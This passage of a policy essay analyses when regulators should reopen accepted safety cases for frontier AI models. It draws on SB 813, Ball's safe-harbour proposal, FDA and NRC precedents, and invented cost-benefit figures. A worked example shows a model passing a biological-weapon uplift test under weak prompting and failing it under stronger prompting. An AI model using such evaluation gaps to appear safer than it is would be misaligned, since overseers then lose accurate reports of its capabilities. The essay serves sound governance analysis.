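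In the first two versions, the certifier would have written its own plan for auditing developers and reducing risks. The Attorney General could have approved or rejected the plan but not modified it, and could have ended the certifier's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm. Under the first version, the state could therefore have decided that a certifier was no longer fit to judge models, while people harmed by a model it had certified still lost in court.

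The rebuttable presumption was a considerable improvement, because it left the evidence open to challenge. The hospital could have tried to show that the certifier never saw the lost connections, or that a careful developer would have noticed them. But it would have needed the test records, and if it could not get them, the court would have sided with the developer.

Under the enacted law, a court can consider that an audit followed an identified standard and decide how much weight to give that. A judge or jury could give a lot of weight to an auditor who reran the tests and very little to one who only read the developer's summary. *Riegel* and *Lohr* distinguish whole categories of review, but under SB 813 a court can look at what a particular auditor did.

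The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the law doesn't define these standards clearly. It also feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, so lawyers would hold the lack of one against a developer. Under the law, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, but a jury might still wonder why a large company never hired an auditor. Since audits are voluntary, this pressure to hire an auditor may be the law's main practical effect on careful developers.

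### Dean Ball's safe harbour

The first version of SB 813 to address AI closely resembled Dean Ball's proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball suggested that governments license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary. In return for certification, developers would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

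The safe harbour would not cover a developer that had been reckless or deceitful. The private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards, and the government could take away the licence of a private body that neglected its work.

Ball's case for this begins with the faults of injury law. A developer cannot know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable care, and it may not find out until years after release, when the technology has changed. Juries can also disagree about the same model. Technical experts could set clearer standards in advance and update them more quickly. Legal protection would give developers a reason to accept standards that a government might lack the knowledge or the votes to impose.

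One objection is that a developer might get more protection than the scrutiny it received would justify. The maker in *Riegel* had gone through a long government review of one fixed design. A certified AI developer might have gone through an equally demanding review, or might have chosen the most lenient of several private bodies. The government could eventually revoke a lenient body's licence, but it would probably learn of the problem only after something had gone wrong.

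Another objection concerns who pays. Ball's safe harbour covers misuse by others, so the hospital would have to sue the criminals, who may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. Ball could answer that the criminals are most to blame, and that makers of ordinary tools aren't usually liable when burglars use them. That answer is fair for a general-purpose model with sensible safeguards. It is less persuasive if the developer released the model because a test wrongly indicated that it could not do what the criminals made it do.

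The exceptions for recklessness and deceit partly address this problem, but the injured person would have to prove them. American courts generally require anyone alleging fraud to describe it in detail at the start, before they can demand the other side's documents. The hospital could hardly describe the twelve lost connections without seeing the records. Unless a whistleblower came forward or the regulator had already reopened the safety case, the developer might win before anyone examined them. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers would raise the same difficulty.

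A 1995 Michigan law similarly protected companies whose drugs the FDA had approved, unless the company had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. One federal appeals court held that, under *Buckman*, patients could not use this exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud. Another let patients try to prove the fraud themselves. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2008 in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent*, but split 4–4 and left it unresolved. A state that based a safe harbour on a federal agency's acceptance could likewise keep the protection but lose the exception for deceit. Congress could avoid this by stating in the federal law that courts may decide whether a developer deceived the agency, and that injured people may see the test records before the court decides.

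## What the cases share, and which reopening rule would suit frontier AI

A lawsuit can test an accepted safety case only after a model has hurt someone. A legislature that wants to catch mistakes earlier has to decide when the regulator may reopen the case, and the regimes in the earlier sections have very different rules for this.

| Regime | First review | Power to inspect afterwards | Grounds for withdrawal | Burden of proof | Time limit |
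| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA device clearance (Menaflex) | Comparison with devices already on sale | Yes, but weak over unfiled trial data | "New information", normally after public comment | FDA | None |
| NRC reactor approval (Byron and Braidwood) | Thorough | Yes | Inadequate protection, breach of a known standard, or a safety gain worth its cost | NRC | None |
| FDA trial agreement (Amarin) | 45-day check of the trial plan | Yes | A substantial scientific issue that emerged after testing began | FDA for the issue, company for the drug | None |
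| FDA drug approval (Makena) | Review of clinical trials | Yes; refusing access is itself a ground | Danger, new evidence, an untrue statement or a failed confirmatory trial | FDA, but only to show that proof is lacking | None |
| British offshore safety case | Specialists test the argument | Yes | Safety measures that the regulator considers insufficient | Operator | Operator's own review every five years |
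| Australian offshore safety case | Full assessment | Yes | A breach, or a revised case that the regulator rejects | Operator | New case every five years |
| Nimrod safety case | Almost none | Yes, but unused | Any | Contractor, in theory | None |
| EU chemicals registration | Completeness check | Yes, without suspicion | No express power, as first adopted, to revoke for poor data | Company | None |
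| EU AI Act | None before release | Yes, including tests of the model | A recall must be "necessary and appropriate" | Commission, for a recall | Five years, for fines only |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Private verifier | Yes | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | New assessment within six months |

None of these regulators lost its power to inspect by accepting a submission. The FDA's power over the Menaflex trial data was weak, but it had been just as weak before the clearance. Executive Order 14300 comes closest to an exception, since it directs the NRC not to revisit risks that another department has already addressed.

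The regimes differ on whether a regulator may act because it has changed its mind about the same evidence. Britain's offshore regulator can, and Australia's can if it asks for a revised case first. The NRC must usually show that the change it wants to require is worth its cost. Much of this difference comes from who bears the burden of proof. If an operator must always be able to show that its platform is safe, a regulator that is no longer convinced has enough reason to act, but a regulator that must prove something is wrong needs more than a change of mind.

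In the table, decisions that followed a thorough first review are not consistently harder to reopen, although American injury law does treat such decisions as more final. British assessors examine a safety case closely and can still reject it later. The FDA clears devices after a fairly quick comparison, but then needs a slow procedure to withdraw the clearance.

### Five possible rules

An AI statute could adopt any of five rules. All except full finality let the regulator inspect the evidence at any time. The rules differ in when the regulator may withdraw an acceptance or add conditions.

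- **No finality:** the regulator may withdraw an acceptance whenever it stops being convinced. Britain's offshore rules come close to this.
- **Fixed term:** the acceptance stands for a set period and then lapses, unless the regulator accepts a new case. Australia's five-yearly resubmission is similar, although the regulator there can also act sooner.
- **Listed grounds:** the acceptance stands until the regulator shows a reopening ground, meaning a fact that the law requires first, such as new evidence or a false statement.
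- **Method only:** the regulator may not object later to how the developer ran an agreed test, but it may reject the conclusion if other evidence contradicts it.
- **Full finality:** the acceptance stands for as long as the model is in use, and the regulator may not reopen the evidence. No regime in the table goes this far.

### A biological test with weak prompting

Suppose a developer claims that its model could not give a novice much help in making a biological weapon. Its evidence is a test of 80 questions about laboratory work, and the regulator's specialists agree that a model which answers fewer than 40 correctly is not dangerous in this way. The testers ask each question once, in plain words. The model answers 22 correctly, the developer reports the result honestly, and the regulator accepts the case. Eight months later, a university group has the same, unchanged model work through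 each question in steps, check its answer and try again, and it answers 47 correctly.

If acceptance is never final, the regulator can suspend the model that afternoon. But it could also do so if the group had reached only 35 and a new agency head found that alarming.

Under a fixed term, the regulator's wait depends on the length of the term. With a six-month term, the developer would have renewed at month six using the same weak prompts, and the regulator would have to wait four months, until month 12. The wait would be the same under a one-year term. It would be 16 months under a two-year term and 52 months under a five-year term, by which time the developer would probably have retired the model.

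Whether a rule of listed grounds allows reopening depends on its wording. If the list includes new evidence about what the model can do, a score of 47 is plainly enough. American drug law has a similar ground, which covers tests by new methods. The NRC's compliance exception would be harder to use. Leaving out the step-by-step method was an omission if the developer had promised to use the best prompting available and the method was already common. But if researchers invented the method in month seven, the developer had met the standard at the time.

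If only the method is final, the regulator can't penalise the developer for asking each question once, because the regulator agreed to that. It can still act on the score of 47, which contradicts the conclusion. If the university group had argued that the prompts were weak without running the test, the regulator would have to try better prompts itself before acting. That would take staff time and access to the model, but it would replace an argument between experts with a measurement.

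Under full finality, the regulator could do nothing and might not even get the transcripts. Officials who thought the danger was real would look for another law, as they did with export controls in June. The developer might then lose its model anyway, with fewer procedural protections.

### When a second look is worth its cost

Reopening a case pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C* + *w* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the case has a material flaw, *d* is the chance that a review finds it, and *H* is the expected harm that withdrawing the flawed model would prevent. *C* is the cost of the review, *w* is the chance that the regulator withdraws a sound model, and *L* is the resulting loss.

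The figures in this example are invented. Let *H* be $500 million and *L* $300 million for a newly released model. A review costs $2 million, finds 60% of flaws and leads to a wrongful withdrawal 2% of the time. The right-hand side is then $8 million, and the review pays if the chance of a flaw is above about 2.7%. If the regulator must hear the developer before withdrawing anything, and this cuts wrongful withdrawals to 0.5%, the review pays from about 1.2%. Protecting developers against wrongful withdrawal therefore makes more reviews worthwhile.

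The chance of a flaw also grows with time. Say it is 2% at acceptance, and that each month brings a 1% chance that a new prompting method or tool undermines the test. The developer retires the model after two years, so the harm that a withdrawal prevents and the loss that it causes both shrink steadily to zero. A single review, with no particular reason for suspicion, then has these results:

| Months after acceptance | Chance of a flaw | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net gain |
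| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | $6.0m | $8.0m | −$2.0m |
| 6 | 7.7% | $17.4m | $6.5m | $10.9m |
| 12 | 13.1% | $19.7m | $5.0m | $14.7m |
| 18 | 18.2% | $13.7m | $3.5m | $10.2m |
| 24 | 23.0% | $0 | $2.0m | −$2.0m |

So the best time for a routine review is after about a year. If nothing undermined the test over time, the chance of a flaw would stay at 2% and the review would always cost $2 million more than it was worth. Knowledge about reactor valves changes much more slowly than knowledge about prompting, which is a reason to be wary of copying the NRC's rule for AI.

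A review is clearly justified once the university group publishes its result, but routine reviews are harder to justify. If a score of 47 in month eight means a 70% chance of a flaw, the expected benefit of a review is about $140 million and the expected cost is $6 million.

*H* is the weakest number here. Carpenter doubted that anyone could yet list the harms from AI, let alone estimate them. The review at month 12 is no longer worth its cost if *H* is below about $127 million, and people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe could easily estimate *H* above or below that figure.

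### What the threat of withdrawal does to investment

The calculation so far assumes that the developer builds the model. Suppose the model costs $850 million to build and test, and is expected to earn $1 billion evenly over two years. A withdrawal after a year would cost the developer half its revenue, so it would go ahead if the chance of that was below 30%. In the table's example, a review at month 12 ends in withdrawal about 10% of the time, including mistaken withdrawals, so the developer would accept the risk. But if officials could withdraw the model in its first month for any reason, a 16% chance of that would be enough to stop the project.

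*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models this problem more generally. A regulator decides whether to allow an activity before anyone knows how it will affect society. Once a firm has started, everyone learns the effect, and the regulator can undo the activity at a cost *k*. If the remaining period is *n* times as long as the first, the regulator undoes the activity only when *n* times the loss per period is greater than *k*. With a *k* of $200 million and an *n* of 4, the regulator would tolerate an activity that cost society $40 million a period, even though with hindsight it should never have allowed it.

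A firm that expects the regulator to undo its work may never start, even if the activity would, on average, benefit both the firm and society. The regulator may then do better by promising not to reopen the case. This is the best theoretical argument for full finality, but it holds only under two conditions. First, the firm must gain less than society does from the activities that the regulator would allow to continue. This may well be true of AI, because users keep much of the benefit. Second, the threat of reversal must turn the firm's expected profit into a loss. With the invented figures, the firm's expected profit stays well above zero under an annual review.

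Even then, Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the regulator may have better options. It could compensate the firm for a reversal, or commit to reversing only the more harmful activities. They warn that a commitment to a lenient standard is hard to enforce. Outsiders can see whether a regulator has reversed a decision it promised to leave alone, but they can hardly tell which standard it applied. Vague reopening grounds have the same weakness. Amarin and the FDA could argue for years about what counts as a "substantial scientific issue", whereas a laboratory with access to the model can check whether the model scores 40.

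A firm can also deliberately make an approval harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook did this when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after regulators had approved the purchase. An AI developer could similarly rush hospitals and banks into building on its accepted model, so that switching it off would hurt them too. To limit this, the regulator could require, as a condition of acceptance, that such customers can fall back on an older model.

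*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) argues for leniency on related grounds. If a good product greatly benefits people other than its maker, the regulator should be readier to approve it and slower to withdraw it, because otherwise the firm will experiment too little. But in the paper's economic model, a bad product does harm at a steady rate until it leaves the market. A regulator can accept some harm of that kind in order to learn about the product, but not a single event that kills thousands, so the argument doesn't carry over to the catastrophic risks in an AI safety case.

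Economists also worry about hold-up, in which a government worsens the terms after a company has spent money it can't recover. The government can do this because the company will carry on as long as it covers its running costs. *Transaction Cost Regulation* (Spiller, 2011) gives an example from San Francisco. In 1895 the city raised its payments to the water company to $5.00 per hydrant per month, in return for extensions and larger pipes. From 1898, after the company had invested, the city cut the rate to $1.75. Investors who expect such treatment invest too little, or only where they can get their money back quickly.

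Spiller thinks utilities are especially exposed because they combine assets with little value in any other use, large economies of scale, and customers throughout the population. Frontier AI has the economies of scale and, increasingly, the customers. Its assets are less exposed than water pipes, since a data centre can also train the next model. Safety tests are an exception, because a study of one model's biological skills has few other uses. If a developer expected the regulator to disregard the results, it would be tempted to cut spending on these tests first.

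Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecoms regulation in five countries and found that long-term investment does not happen unless the government can make credible commitments. They also found that many procedures can work, as long as something restrains arbitrary action. Britain's offshore industry fits this finding, because its regulator is independent and operators can go to court.

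There is little direct evidence on how the risk of having an approval withdrawn affects investment. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to market spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than later ones, and estimated that the delay adds upwards of 7% to the total cost of a new high-risk device. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) found more innovation and more new firms after the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device. Both studies concern the burden of getting a product to market, so they can't show how firms respond to the risk of losing an approval later.

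### Political misuse and thin submissions

Officials who can reopen any accepted safety case might use that power to punish a company. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received very different treatment. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order if someone had reported a jailbreak in OpenAI's model.

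To guard against this, a developer would need an exclusive procedure like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and grounds that outsiders can check. The law could also require equal treatment. If the regulator retested one accepted model with a new prompting method, it would have to retest every accepted model of similar capability the same way and publish the scores. With five such models and reviews at $2 million each, that would cost $10 million. Officials could still choose a method they expected the targeted model to fail, but the published scores would show whether rival models failed too.

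Full finality has the opposite fault, because it rewards a developer for not looking for flaws. Suppose a thorough test costs $5 million and has a 15% chance of revealing a flaw that would delay release, and the delay would cost $100 million. Running the test then costs the developer $20 million on average. Under full finality, a flaw missed before acceptance can't later undo it, so the developer saves that money by skipping the test.

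Now suppose the regulator can withdraw the acceptance if it finds a flaw that the developer missed, which would cost the developer $300 million. If the regulator finds 60% of such flaws, skipping the test costs the developer 0.15 × 0.6 × $300 million = $27 million on average, and the test is worth running. If the regulator finds only 40%, skipping the test costs $18 million, and the developer is again better off skipping it. Listing missed flaws in the statute as a ground for withdrawal therefore achieves little unless the regulator inspects often enough to find them.

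A regulator will sometimes refuse a thin submission in the first place, as the D.C. Circuit hoped in the Petrocoal case, but it can't demand a test that nobody has thought of yet. A better argument for finality is that an agency that can always look again has less reason to look properly the first time. The Nimrod safety case supports this argument.

The list of grounds for reopening can discourage developers from looking for harms. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study a firm that can search for harms before launch and a regulator that can investigate afterwards. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines firms whose harm is known, a firm has no reason to search, because finding a problem only exposes it to a fine. One remedy they consider is to let the regulator try to ban a product without proof of harm, so that a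 firm might search to avoid an unnecessary ban. Another is to limit the fines.

The developer in the biological example could face the same problem. If its own staff discovered the better prompts in month five, a rule with listed grounds would give it a reason to hide the discovery, which would be a ground for withdrawal. A fixed term would help if renewal required a new test with current methods. The problem is probably milder for AI than Figueroa and colleagues suggest, because they mainly consider products that firms can't easily modify. An AI developer that finds a weakness early can often add a safeguard and keep selling.

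### What two published proposals say about revocation

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US agency that would certify frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. While a model was in training, the agency would set a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Agreement on the final list would imply that a model that met every requirement was ready for release. After training, the developer would run the experiments. The agency would repeat a sample of them, with full access to the model, and might not tell the developer which ones it chose.

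This plan resembles the method-only rule, because the two sides agree on the tests beforehand but the agency keeps testing after release. The agency and the developer would periodically retest the model with the most advanced prompting and tools available, and certificates would not need regular renewal. In the biological example, a retest in month eight could have produced the score of 47 without a university's help.

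The plan is less clear about what should follow. The agency could suspend or revoke a certificate after an inspection, but inspections would check whether the developer was meeting the conditions of its certificate, and this developer had met them. For problems found after release, *Certified Safe* describes developers retraining the model against the threat, generally without pausing deployment. That seems reasonable for a minor fault. For biological risk, the statute should also say how long the developer may keep trying before it must withdraw the model.

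Sexton wants every decision to release or block a model to be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible, but does not propose a length of term or a list of grounds for reversal. This suggests accepting a release for a fixed term, and an order blocking a model, like the one against Fable, would lapse unless officials renewed it. But if officials could reverse a release at any time and for any reason, developers would be open to the favouritism that Sexton criticises, so an acceptance needs some protection from reversal during its term.

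Money is another constraint. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million according to Sexton, who wants at least $100 million a year. At the invented price of $2 million per review, the present budget would pay for seven reviews and leave $1 million for everything else.

A combination of the rules would work better for the biological test than any single rule. The acceptance would last a year, and to renew it the developer would have to repeat the test with current prompting, even if nobody suspected a fault. During the year, the regulator could withdraw the acceptance only on grounds that others can check, such as a repeatable score of 40 or more. The developer would not be penalized for using the agreed prompts. In month eight, the regulator would rerun the university group's test and give the developer a short time to respond. If the rerun confirmed the score of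 47, the regulator would suspend the model. If the model scored only 38, the acceptance would stand until month 12.
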